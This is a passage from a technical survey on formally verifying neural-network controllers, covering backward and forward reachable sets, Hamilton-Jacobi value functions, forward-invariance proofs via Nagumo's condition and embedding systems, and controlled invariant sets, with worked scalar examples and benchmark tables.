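There may be several such states, because a network often has no inverse. The two-neuron network that computes |x| produces outputs between 0.5 and 1 on two separate intervals, [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]. The smallest interval containing both also includes 0, where the output is 0. In a larger network, each combination of ReLU branches can contribute a separate piece. Clement, Pierro and colleagues point out in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) that computing the exact set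 of inputs behind a given set of outputs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

Forward analysis also benefits from a small initial set, over which most neurons never change sign. A backward tool must begin by assuming that the earlier state could be anywhere in the operating domain, the region where the engineer expects the system to stay. For the unicycle, Akinwande and colleagues use a domain that is 24 units wide in both position coordinates and includes every heading. Over a region this large, the signs of many more neurons are undecided, and the bounds on sines and cosines are loose.

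Under continuous feedback, reversing time avoids the inversion. The loop becomes x′ = −f(x, π(x), w), and a forward method applied to this equation computes the backward set. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses the forward tool NNV in this way. The method does not carry over directly to a sample-and-hold loop, because the command there depends on the state at the last reading, which a computation in reversed time has not reached yet.

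### Computing outer and inner boxes

For discrete-time loops, Akinwande and colleagues enclose the may-reachable set in a box. Their algorithm, DRiPy, extends to nonlinear plants a refinement scheme that Everett and colleagues published for linear ones in 2023:

1. Take the operating domain as the range of possible earlier states.
2. Encode the controller and the plant's polyhedral enclosures over this range as a mixed-integer program, and require the next state to lie in the target.
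3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable that satisfies the constraints. These values form a box.
4. Use the box as the new range, over which the enclosures are tighter, and repeat. Stop when the volume hardly changes or after ten rounds.

The scalar loop shows the effect of step 4, using the parallel linear bounds instead of an exact encoding. For states in [−L, L], these bounds are −2x ± L, so the next state lies within 0.1L of 0.9x. A state that may reach |x| ≤ 0.5 in one step then satisfies

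|x| ≤ (0.5 + 0.1L)/0.9

Starting from L = 2, the successive bounds are 0.778, 0.642 and 0.627, and they settle at 0.625. The true bound is 0.556, so refinement removes most but not all of the excess.

For the goal, Akinwande and colleagues look for a smaller box inside the outer one. They accept a candidate only if a forward over-approximation of its next states lies entirely inside the target. This check makes the result sound no matter how the algorithm chose the candidate. They propose three ways to choose it:

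- SHARP shrinks the outer box toward its centre, with a separate factor for each side. This takes many forward checks and always keeps the same centre.
- CRISP samples points in the outer box and keeps those that land in the target. It then takes the largest box inside the convex hull of these points.
- CLEAN finds the largest box that contains none of the samples that missed the target, which requires another mixed-integer program.

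CLEAN is meant for irregular sets. If the update rule were x → |x| and the target were [0.5, 1], the successful samples would lie in [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], whose convex hull is [−1, 1]. CRISP's candidate would then include 0 and fail the forward check, while CLEAN could return one of the two intervals.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the algorithms on three benchmarks. They trained their own controllers to imitate model predictive control, in three sizes per benchmark:

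| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Hidden layers | Neurons per layer (small, medium, large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, an actuated cart | 4 | 20 steps of 0.1 s | 3 | 50, 100, 200 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 steps of 0.2 s | 1 | 250, 500, 1,000 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 10 steps of 0.1 s | 3 | 32, 64, 128 |

The unicycle task differs from the competition's. The goal is a region around the point (2, 2), and the unsafe set is a small square around the origin. The printed operating domain limits the speed to between −1 and 1, although the car starts at 1.5. This may be a misprint. If the computation did use that range, the backward sets would leave out faster predecessor states.

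For outer boxes, the comparison is with HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool. These are the results for the medium controllers after five steps backward:

| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy without refinement | DRiPy with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.139 | 2.6 s, volume 0.157 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

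On attitude control, HyBReach-MILP's box fills about 63% of the operating domain and so rules out little, whereas the refined DRiPy box fills about 0.02%. Part of the difference arises because HyBReach-MILP often reached the limit of 900 s per solver call.

Inner boxes were harder to find. BURNS, the only earlier tool for nonlinear loops, found a set about 1.7 times as large as CRISP's for the medium TORA controller. It found none on the other two benchmarks, although Akinwande and colleagues were running their own reimplementation of it. For the medium controllers on those benchmarks, CRISP found a box of volume 0.034 for the unicycle in about two minutes and one of volume 0.00067 for attitude control in about 95 minutes. The goal has volume 1 in both. The true sets' volumes are unknown, so these figures don't show how much of them CRISP missed. But a small inner box is harder to use in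 a proof, because a forward set has to fit inside it.

### FaBRIC: forward and backward sets that meet

FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification) divides the horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. The reach property holds if the forward over-approximation at step F lies inside the inner backward set of the goal. The avoid property holds if no forward set up to step F intersects the unsafe set and the forward set at step F does not intersect any of the outer backward sets from the unsafe set.

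In the scalar loop with F = 5 and B = 2, five forward steps from [−1, 1] give [−0.590, 0.590], and two backward steps from the goal give [−0.617, 0.617]. The first interval lies inside the second, which proves that every trajectory is in the goal after seven steps.

Because backward steps usually take more computation, Akinwande and colleagues use forward steps for at least three quarters of the horizon. On the unicycle the division is 47 forward and 3 backward. They compare FaBRIC with OvertPoly's forward analysis, which needs one run for both properties, while FaBRIC needs one run for each. The times for the medium controllers are in seconds:

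| Benchmark | Forward only | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude control | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

FaBRIC more than halves the total time on the unicycle, and for the large controller it is 3.7 times as fast. On the other two benchmarks, forward analysis alone is faster. The unicycle gain is surprisingly large, given that only 3 of the 50 steps run backward. The last forward steps may take most of the time, which would explain it, but Akinwande and colleagues do not give a breakdown. They chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating that choice to future work.

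### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability represents the backward set by assigning every state a number whose sign shows whether the state belongs to the set, rather than by enclosing the set in a shape. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin published a time-dependent formulation in 2005, and Fisac and colleagues treated reach-avoid problems in 2015. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) builds on both.

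The method needs two margin functions, usually signed distances. The function ℓ(x) is zero or negative exactly in the goal, and g(x) is positive exactly in the unsafe set. A trajectory that starts from state x at time t has a score of min over s ∈ [t, T] of max{ℓ(x(s)), max over τ ∈ [t, s] of g(x(τ))}, where s is the arrival time and T is the deadline. This score is the trajectory's robustness for "avoid until reach" with the sign reversed. The value V(x, t) is the score when the control minimizes it and the disturbance maximizes it.

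- If V(x, t) ≤ 0, some control strategy reaches the goal safely by the deadline, whatever the disturbance does.
- If V(x, t) > 0, no strategy can guarantee this.

A solver doesn't have to try all strategies, because V satisfies an equation at every state and time, called a variational inequality:

max{ min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ − V }, g − V } = 0

Here H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which the plant's motion changes V. It equals ∇V · f(x, u, w) for the control u that makes it smallest against the disturbance w that makes it largest. The terms have these meanings:

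- **∂V/∂t + H** is the total rate of change of V along the trajectory. Where this term is zero and decides the equation, V stays constant as the state moves, because the best arrival time is still ahead.
- **ℓ − V** prevents V from exceeding ℓ in safe play, since counting the present moment as the arrival already gives the score ℓ.
- **g − V** prevents V from falling below g, since later progress cannot undo a present safety violation.

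At the deadline no time remains, so V(x, T) is the larger of ℓ(x) and g(x). The solver starts from these values and works backward in time.

The scalar loop under continuous feedback, x′ = −x, has a solution that we can write down. Let ℓ = |x| − 0.5 and g = |x| − 2. With one second left, the trajectory shrinks to 37% of its starting value, so

V = max(0.37|x| − 0.5, |x| − 2)

From x = 1 the value is −0.13, and the loop reaches the goal. From x = 1.5 it is 0.05, and time runs out just before the loop reaches the goal. From x = 2.5 it is 0.5, which comes from g because the state is already unsafe.

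In the version of the equation for avoidance alone, ℓ describes the unsafe set, there is no term with g, and we choose the control to maximize V. The dangerous states are then those where V is zero or less, so we need to know which set ℓ describes to interpret the sign of V.

### A fixed controller or the best one

The example above used the network's command u = −2x, but the general definition of V optimises over u. To verify a particular network, the solver must set u = π(x), which leaves only the disturbance to optimise in H.

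The two computations can give different answers for the same state. In the scalar loop, the network reaches the goal within one second from |x| ≤ 1.36. The best controller that can use any command between −4 and 4 reaches it in time from every safe state. For example, u = −4 brings the state from just below 2 to 0.5 in less than 0.6 s. A best-control computation would therefore accept a start at x = 1.8, from which this network fails. It can still rule out a specification, because no network can succeed from a starting state where the best controller fails.

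Both computations treat the controller as acting continuously. Adding the held commands as state variables would represent sample-and-hold control but would make the problem larger.

### The size of the grid

The classical solvers store V at every point of a grid over the state space. With 50 points per axis, the unicycle's four state variables need 50⁴ = 6.25 million points, which take 25 megabytes at four bytes each. Adding its two held commands raises the count to about 15.6 billion. The quadrotor's twelve state variables need 50¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ points, or about a billion terabytes.

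The benchmark's network reads all twelve of the quadrotor's variables, so any of them can affect the commands. This makes it hard to shrink the grid by leaving some out, even though altitude in the plant model, for instance, does not depend on north and east position.

### Learned value functions

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network trained to output V for any state and time. Training evaluates the left-hand side of the variational inequality at random states and times and adjusts the network to bring that value closer to zero.

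*Implicit DeepReach* extends this to plants whose best control and worst disturbance must be found by numerical optimisation. Li and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, training can treat these optimal inputs as constants when it computes gradients, so it does not have to differentiate through the optimiser. On a pursuit problem with two state variables, the volume of the learned set differed by 0.11% from that of a grid solution. They had no grid solution for the versions with 10 and 50 variables, so they compared predictions with simulated runs. Of the states from which the network predicted capture, 94.7% led to capture in the 10-variable version and 85.4% in the 50-variable version.

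They also tested a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. It has to reach a target region in wind without hitting the ground or pitching too far. The network classified 2,048 random starting states, and simulations followed the controls derived from it. Of the 922 states with predicted success, 90.8% reached the target, 7.7% crashed and 1.5% ran out of time:

| Prediction | States | Reached | Crashed | Timed out |
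|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, V at most −0.05 | 825 | 791 | 27 | 7 |
| Success, V between −0.05 and 0 | 97 | 46 | 44 | 7 |
| Failure, V above 0 | 1,126 | 62 | 911 | 153 |

Predictions of success close to the boundary were right less than half the time. Requiring a margin of 0.05 removed most of the crashes but left 27. The simulated wind also came from the learned value function, so the real worst case could be worse.

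These failures show why a learned value function is not a proof. A small training loss means the equation nearly holds at the sampled points. It does not bound the error in V, and even a tiny error can change the sign of V near the boundary.

### Statistical and formal checks

A statistical check can bound how often such errors occur. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) apply one to a two-drone race with six state variables per drone. They sample pairs of nearby starting states, apply the same control sequence to both and record how far the trajectories drift apart. They certify a state if its simulated run reaches the goal safely with enough margin to absorb the largest recorded drift.

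The number of samples follows from scenario optimisation, a theory of how well a bound fitted to random samples holds for new ones:

N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d)

The risk ε is the allowed probability of a violation, β is the probability of drawing misleading samples, and d is the number of quantities to fit. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and d = 1, about 158 samples are enough. Reducing ε to 0.001 would take about 15,800.

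This guarantee is much weaker than a proof over all states. The probability that a random sample is both certified and unsafe is at most 10%, so if only a fifth of the samples were certified, half of those could be unsafe. The guarantee also applies only to states drawn as in the check, and Smith and colleagues state that it does not cover the states a drone meets in flight. They use the certified regions to decide when to trust the learned controller and when to switch to a model-based fallback.

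Formal checks cover every state in a region. Clement and colleagues train a value network V for a fixed controller and use a mixed-integer program to prove two conditions:

- Wherever V(x) ≤ 0, the state x satisfies the safety constraint.
- Wherever V(x) ≤ 0, the next state also has V ≤ 0.

Together they show that a trajectory starting in the region V ≤ 0 stays there and remains safe. The proof does not require V to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so errors in training can make the region smaller without making the result wrong. The proof does not establish that the system reaches a goal.

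Clement and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, and their plants have two to six state variables. The proved regions contained on average 97% of the states that simulation found safe for a pendulum, 95% for a three-variable unicycle, 70% for a robot arm and 45% for a pole on a cart. Training and proof together took about 2 to 33 minutes on average. The proof replaces the plant with a ReLU network fitted to the real equations, so the guarantee applies to the real plant only if the fit is exact inside the region. They suggest an added margin could cover the fitting error.

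One experiment with a small racing car shows how much such assumptions matter. The proof assumes a free corridor of constant width and no steering delay. In simulations with a 0.11 s delay, disturbances and random obstacles, the controller covered by the proof hit an obstacle in four of five runs. A filter avoided collisions in all five. It used the same value function to choose between this controller and an ordinary path follower, with braking as a last resort.

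A proved region can also be too small to use. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) verify functions that assign a value to each pair of state and command. A filter based on such a function can check a command at run time without a plant model, although the proof still needs one. With an ordinary network, the verified region was empty on all four tasks. A network that multiplies a state part by a command part gave regions of reported size 0.47 to 0.69.

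### When the controller has only an estimate of the state

The methods above assume that the controller reads the exact state. Lin and colleagues allow for an estimate x + e instead, where the error e can be any value within given bounds. The loop becomes

x′ = f(x, π(x + e), w)

The error e enters the equation as another disturbance, and the solver computes the combination of e and w that is worst for safety. It can do this exactly for a simple controller. For a network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network could output from any estimate near each grid point, and the solver then uses the worst command in that range. The computed dangerous set can therefore be too large but never too small, apart from the grid solver's numerical error.

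Lin and colleagues first consider an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The bounds on the network's errors came from a set of test images. The starting state was provably safe for bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the original controller failed, but other settings of its two gains remained safe. Each computation used about a million grid points and took at most 2 s.

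The other case is a rover that navigates between obstacles in the dark. While its headlights are off, the position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction. For each state, the analysis gives the longest time the rover can safely drive before turning them on. Bounding the network's commands over a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes, and solving for V took about 20 s. Lin and colleagues also simulated the predictive controller that the network imitates, running 10,000 simulations with random errors starting from each grid state. These missed many unsafe states that the solver found, because random errors rarely combine in the worst way.

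In a simpler rover test with a single obstacle, Lin and colleagues compared their grid method with NNV, which propagates sets and encloses them in a box at every step. NNV's dangerous set was 1.9 times as large after 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 s, as wrapping error accumulated. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took 27 s on a GPU. But the rover has only three state variables, and the grid method would run out of memory long before it reached the quadrotor's twelve.

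## Proving a set forward invariant by testing its boundary

Reachable sets cover a finite period, but forward invariance has to hold forever. Suppose a closed loop follows x′ = 0.01x from the initial set [−0.9, 0.9]. An exact computation over 10 s shows that every trajectory stays inside [−1, 1], with the largest state at 0.995. About half a second later, the trajectory from 0.9 leaves the interval. A longer horizon would reveal this exit, but no finite horizon rules out a later one.

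A finite computation can prove that a set S is invariant only if the same argument can be repeated from where it ends. In discrete time, it is enough to show that every step from S ends in S. In continuous time, it is enough to check the motion at the boundary of S, because a trajectory must cross the boundary to leave.

### One-step containment

Let F(x, w) be the next state of a discrete-time loop. A set S is forward invariant exactly when F(x, w) lies in S for every x in S and every allowed disturbance w. By induction, every trajectory that starts in S then stays in S. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, apply this argument to neural controllers. They treat the plant and controller as one function and use α,β-CROWN to prove that this function maps a box of states into itself.

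An over-approximation of the step also proves S invariant if it fits inside S. In the scalar loop with Euler steps of 0.1, linear bounds with α = 1/2 put the next state in [−1, 1], which is just enough to prove [−1, 1] invariant. Separate intervals give [−1.3, 1.3], which is too wide to prove it.

A set that fails the test can still be used to build an invariant one. The cart whose velocity reverses after every step can go from the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] to x = 2, so the box is not invariant. But every state returns to where it started after two steps, so the union of the box and the states reached after one step is invariant. More generally, if every trajectory from S is back in S after k steps, then S and all the states reached in between form an invariant set. This helps with control loops that overshoot before they settle.

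### Nagumo's condition

The test for continuous time is a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. A closed set is forward invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point does not point out of the set, whatever the disturbance. On a box, this gives one inequality per face:

- Where xᵢ is at its upper limit, xᵢ′ ≤ 0.
- Where xᵢ is at its lower limit, xᵢ′ ≥ 0.

The other components of the motion only move the state along the face. A box has two faces per state variable, so the unicycle needs 8 inequalities and the quadrotor 24. Each inequality must hold at every point of its face.

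*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* takes the theorem from Franco Blanchini's survey *Set invariance in control* (1999). The theorem assumes that the set is closed, meaning that it contains its boundary, and that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state, defined for all later time.

If solutions are not unique, the test can pass a set that is not forward invariant. The equation x′ = √|x| has speed 0 at x = 0, so the set of all x ≤ 0 passes. But x(t) = t²/4 also solves the equation, starting at 0 and leaving the set. A locally Lipschitz right-hand side, which reachability tools such as POLAR already require, rules this out. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks keep the right-hand side locally Lipschitz because the slopes of these functions are bounded.

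The condition also assumes that the controller updates its command continuously as the state changes. Under sample-and-hold control, the state can leave the set between two readings even if the boundary test passes.

In the scalar loop x′ = x + u, the boundary of [−1, 1] consists of two points, and the test needs the controller's output only at those points. At x = 1 the controller outputs −2, so x′ = −1, and at x = −1 it outputs 2, so x′ = 1. The motion points inward at both ends, which proves [−1, 1] invariant. Bounding u over the whole interval instead gives [−2, 2], which makes the test inconclusive because x′ at x = 1 could then be anything from −1 to 3.

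Linear bounds over the whole interval also work here, but with no margin. The bound u ≤ −2x + 1 gives x′ ≤ −x + 1, which is 0 at x = 1.

### Inclusion functions

With two or more state variables, a face contains infinitely many points, so the test needs bounds on the motion over the whole face. An inclusion function provides these bounds. It takes a box of inputs and returns a box that contains every value of the original function on those inputs.

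Replacing each elementary operation in a function with its interval version gives a "natural" inclusion function. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents npinterval, which automates this by adding an interval data type to numpy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. The version it describes does not account for floating-point rounding.

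Another kind uses bounds on the derivatives. It evaluates the function at one reference point and adds the most that the function can change between there and the edges of the box. Jafarpour and colleagues compare several variants on a pair of functions, with x₁ and x₂ both in [−0.1, 0.1]:

| Method | (x₁ + x₂)² | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 0.04] | [−0.18, 0.22] | |
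| Natural | [0, 0.04] | [−0.22, 0.22] | 0.002 ms |
| Derivatives, from the centre | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.24, 0.24] | 0.016 ms |
| Derivatives, from a corner, one variable at a time | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.18, 0.22] | 0.23 ms |

No method is best for both functions, but the overlap of two valid ranges is also valid. Intersecting the natural and corner results gives the exact range for each function here. Derivative bounds also tighten faster as boxes shrink, because their excess falls roughly with the square of the box's width, rather than with the width itself as for natural inclusion functions.

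The inclusion function for a closed loop must preserve the controller's stabilising effect. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* therefore bounds the network N over a region by two parallel linear functions:

Cx + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ Cx + d₂

These bounds are "localised", meaning they hold only in that region. A smaller region usually narrows the gap between d₁ and d₂. If J_x and J_u contain the plant's derivatives with respect to the state and the command, the state enters the bound on x′ through J_x + J_u·C. In the scalar loop this is 1 + 1·(−2) = −1, so the bound preserves the negative feedback. Computing the network bounds separately on each face tightens them further.

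### The embedding system

An embedding system treats the box itself as something that moves. For a plant with n state variables it has 2n of its own, a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit hᵢ for each:

- lᵢ′ is the lower bound on xᵢ′ over the face where xᵢ = lᵢ.
- hᵢ′ is the upper bound on xᵢ′ over the face where xᵢ = hᵢ.

Each face moves outward at least as fast as any trajectory on it, so no trajectory can overtake it. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the moving box always contains the reachable set. We can therefore follow a single trajectory of the embedding system instead of infinitely many trajectories of the original loop. The competition tool immrax constructs inclusion functions and embedding systems automatically in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing on GPUs.

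One evaluation of the 2n initial rates can prove the box invariant, without following that trajectory. If every lower limit has an initial rate of zero or more, and every upper limit has an initial rate of zero or less, then no motion on any face points outward, so Nagumo's condition holds and the box is invariant. If the inclusion function gives exact ranges, a failed test proves that the box is not invariant. For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, a mixed-integer program can compute exact ranges.

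Following the trajectory is still useful because it produces more invariant sets. Suppose the first box passes the test and the inclusion function is monotone, meaning that a smaller input box never produces bounds outside those of a larger one. Then the box never grows, and every box along the way is also invariant. The boxes converge to a final box, which every trajectory starting in the first box approaches.

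Adding a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1 to the scalar loop gives x′ = x + u + w. With exact bounds on the faces, the upper limit follows h′ = −h + 0.1. Starting from h = 1,

h(t) = 0.1 + 0.9e⁻ᵗ

and the lower limit is −h(t). The intervals shrink toward [−0.1, 0.1]. No smaller interval around zero is invariant, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 pushes the state toward 0.1.

Running the embedding system backward in time makes the boxes grow for as long as they pass the test. If the actuator limits u to between −4 and 4, the intervals in this example grow toward [−3.9, 3.9]. Above 3.9, even the strongest command cannot hold the state against the worst disturbance.

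### Where boxes fail

Some stable loops have no invariant box. For example, take

- x₁′ = −0.1x₁ + x₂
- x₂′ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

Trajectories spiral slowly toward the origin. On the face of the unit box where x₁ = 1, the rate x₁′ = −0.1 + x₂ reaches 0.9 at the corner where x₂ = 1, so trajectories leave the box there. Changing the box's proportions does not help, because a box with half-widths a and b would need b ≤ 0.1a for the faces x₁ = ±a and a ≤ 0.1b for the faces x₂ = ±b, which is impossible for positive a and b. Moving the box away from the origin does not work either.

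A disc does work. The squared distance from the origin, r² = x₁² + x₂², has the derivative

(r²)′ = 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′ = −0.2r²

The distance to the origin always decreases, so every disc centered at the origin is forward invariant. Lyapunov and barrier methods extend this idea by describing sets with a function such as r².

Boxes also fail when the state includes a position x₁ and its velocity x₂. Since x₁′ = x₂, any positive velocity at the upper limit of the position carries the state out of the box. No box that contains a range of positions and velocities around zero can therefore be invariant, however good the controller is.

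A linear change of coordinates can repair this. Suppose the controller is u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, so that x₂′ = −2x₁ − 3x₂. In the new coordinates y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂, the loop becomes

- y₁′ = −y₁
- y₂′ = −2y₂

The two new variables shrink independently, so every box around the origin in y is invariant. In the original coordinates, such a box is a slanted parallelogram that contains high positions only with low or negative velocities.

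This repair works whenever the linearised loop splits into directions that each decay without rotating. If the loop rotates, it must decay at least as fast as it rotates. In the spiral above, the decay rate is 0.1 and the rotation rate is 1, so no parallelogram is invariant.

*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* extends the one-evaluation test to such sets, which are called parallelotopes in n dimensions. The method changes coordinates to y = Tx, where T is an invertible matrix, and adds a first layer to the network that converts y back to x. It bounds the plant's derivatives in the original coordinates and then transforms the result, because rewriting the plant's equations in terms of y tends to produce complicated formulas with loose interval bounds.

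### Two vehicles with eight state variables

The paper tests the method on two vehicles that move in two dimensions, a leader and a follower. Each has two position and two velocity variables, and a disturbance of up to 0.005 acts on each acceleration. A saturation function keeps the commanded accelerations below 20.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons controls the leader. It learned from 5.7 million examples from a model predictive controller that drives to the origin around four circular obstacles. The follower uses a proportional-derivative controller, which computes its command from the differences in position and velocity between the two vehicles.

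The construction has five steps:

1. Simulate the loop without disturbances until it comes to rest near the origin.
2. Bound the network with CROWN over a small box around this resting state.
3. Linearise the loop there. All eight decay rates are real and lie between 0.93 and 6, so nothing rotates.
4. Take T from this linearisation and choose a box in the new coordinates, with half-widths between 0.05 and 0.11.
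5. Evaluate the embedding system once on this box.

The box passes, and the check takes 0.38 s. Integrating the embedding system forward and backward with Euler steps then gives a nested family of 93 invariant parallelotopes in about 40 s. The integration is approximate, but the one-evaluation test can check each set separately, so a proof does not have to rely on the integration.

The first of these sets keeps the leader's position within 0.06 of the resting state in each coordinate. The obstacles come no closer than about 3.4 to the origin. The result therefore shows that the vehicles stay near the resting state once they are there, but the drive around the obstacles needs a separate proof.

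### Curved coordinates

Song and colleagues point out that such a test does not provide a new candidate set when the first one fails. Their method searches for one by learning a nonlinear change of coordinates, which works because any invertible transformation preserves invariance. If a square is invariant in the new coordinates, so is the corresponding set in the original ones, however curved it is. For the slow spiral, a transformation that maps a disc onto a square would make the square invariant in the new coordinates.

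The controller stays fixed. The candidate set is the cube in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and the method trains an invertible neural network to map states to these coordinates. During training, it follows sampled states for three steps and penalises those that leave a slightly smaller cube. The samples come from the interior and the boundary, from a search for the worst states, and from boundary states that caused problems earlier.

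Success on samples doesn't prove that every state in the cube stays there after one step, so α,β-CROWN then checks whether this holds for the whole cube. It bounds a function that converts a state to the original coordinates, applies the controller and one plant step, and converts the result back. If the check succeeds, the corresponding set in the original coordinates is forward invariant for the discrete-time model.

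Song and colleagues found a proved set for all 45 controllers they tested. They had trained the controllers by reinforcement learning, and the largest plant was an aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in a vertical plane. The table compares the volumes of the sets with the volume of a region that domain experts preferred:

| Plant | State variables | Controllers | Volume of proved sets | Preferred volume |
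|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.93 to 1.31 | 1.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 | 0.033 to 1.35 | 0.896 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 5 | 0.008 to 0.013 | 51.2 |

The aircraft sets have about 0.02% of the preferred region's volume, although they extend at least as far as that region in three of the six variables. They must be thin and slanted, since they fill about 0.3% of the smallest box around them. An operator would have to check a combination of all six variables to know whether a starting state is covered. Song and colleagues estimated the volumes by random sampling, but the invariance proofs do not depend on these estimates.

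The comparison method, an existing one that trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, found no invariant set for any controller. Song and colleagues ran it with the controller frozen and acknowledge that it was not designed for fixed controllers, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard the 45 cases are. The proofs also don't account for disturbances, and they apply to a continuous-time plant only with an extra margin for its motion between steps.

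### Reaching an invariant set and staying there

A small invariant set is much more useful when combined with forward reachability. Suppose an invariant set S does not overlap the unsafe set A. If the over-approximation R̂(t*) lies inside S at some time t*, and R̂(t) does not overlap A at any time up to t*, then every trajectory is safe forever. The reachability computation can stop at t*, which limits how much error it accumulates.

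The scalar loop with the disturbance shows how to choose S. All trajectories from [−1, 1] approach [−0.1, 0.1], but the computed interval never fits inside it, because h(t) stays above 0.1. A slightly larger member of the nested family avoids this problem. The interval [−0.15, 0.15] is also invariant, and the computed interval enters it after 2.9 s. This proves

eventually[0,3] always[0,∞) (|x| ≤ 0.15)

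even though the reachability computation covers only 3 s.

The initial set can be split into pieces that enter S at different times, or enter different safe invariant sets, and the proof still covers all time.

The same approach could prove that the quadrotor's altitude stays in [0.94, 1.06] forever, which is the strictest reading of "remain". The altitude band alone cannot be the invariant set, because a drone near the top may still be climbing. The set must also limit the vertical velocity and the other variables that affect the climb, and the forward computation must end inside all of these limits.

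### What some controller could keep safe

A set is forward invariant under a particular controller, whereas it is controlled invariant if allowed commands can keep every state that starts in the set inside it. Controlled invariance is therefore a property of the plant and its allowed commands. In the scalar loop without disturbances, the interval [−4, 4] is controlled invariant if u can take any value from −4 to 4. But a network that outputs u = −0.5x gives x′ = 0.5x, so every nonzero state eventually leaves the interval.

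The largest controlled invariant set within the safe states is useful even when the controller is a given network, as is a best-control computation in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. No controller with the same command limits can remain safe forever from a state outside the set. Inside the set, a safety filter can replace the network's command with one that keeps the state in the set.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the largest controlled invariant set from inside and outside for discrete-time plants. The inner approximation starts with all permitted states as the candidate. For each box of states, the method searches for a single command that takes the whole box back into the candidate. If it finds none, it halves the box and tries again, discarding boxes that fail at the smallest allowed size. Discarding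 boxes shrinks the candidate, so the method must check the remaining boxes again. When a full pass removes nothing, the remaining boxes form a controlled invariant set.

The difficult part is searching through infinitely many commands. Ye and colleagues bound the next state by a box whose edges move linearly as the command changes. This box can start or stop fitting inside the candidate only when one of its edges crosses an edge of a candidate box. These crossings divide the commands into finitely many regions, so testing one command per region is enough.

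A similar iteration finds states that lie outside the largest set because every command leads to a forbidden or already excluded state. The remaining states are undetermined, and the region they cover shrinks at finer resolutions.

In both of their examples, the neural network models the plant and there is no learned controller. One network, with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons, predicts how a car moves within its lane. At the finest resolution of 1,024 divisions per axis, computing the inner set took 3.8 s with steering limited to 5 degrees and 0.9 s with 10 degrees. The other network, with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, predicts a turbulent flow that a point has to navigate. Computing the inner set for this network took 80 s with 1,024 divisions per axis and 34 minutes with 4,096.

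Both plants have only two state variables, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially as state variables are added. As with Clement and colleagues' proofs, the guarantee applies to the learned model, not the real plant. Ye and colleagues leave disturbances and other uncertainty to future work.

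## Lyapunov and barrier functions as certificates

The slow spiral has no invariant box, but every disc around the origin is invariant, which we proved with one line of algebra about r². This argument extends to other systems if we replace r² with a function V that assigns a number to every state. To prove that a sublevel set {V ≤ c} is invariant, we check a single inequality on its edge, V = c, instead of a separate test on each face of a box. V serves as a certificate because anyone can check the inequality without simulating a trajectory or knowing how V was found.

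### Invariance and convergence from a decreasing function

Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate

V′(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x))

where the gradient ∇V contains the slope of V in each state variable. Computing V′ takes only the plant's equations and the controller, not a solution of the differential equation.

If V′ < 0 at every state where V = c, then {V ≤ c} is forward invariant. A trajectory that left the set would have a last moment at which V = c, with V > c immediately afterward, which is impossible if V′ < 0 at that moment. The condition on V′ is Nagumo's condition for a set whose boundary is given by V.

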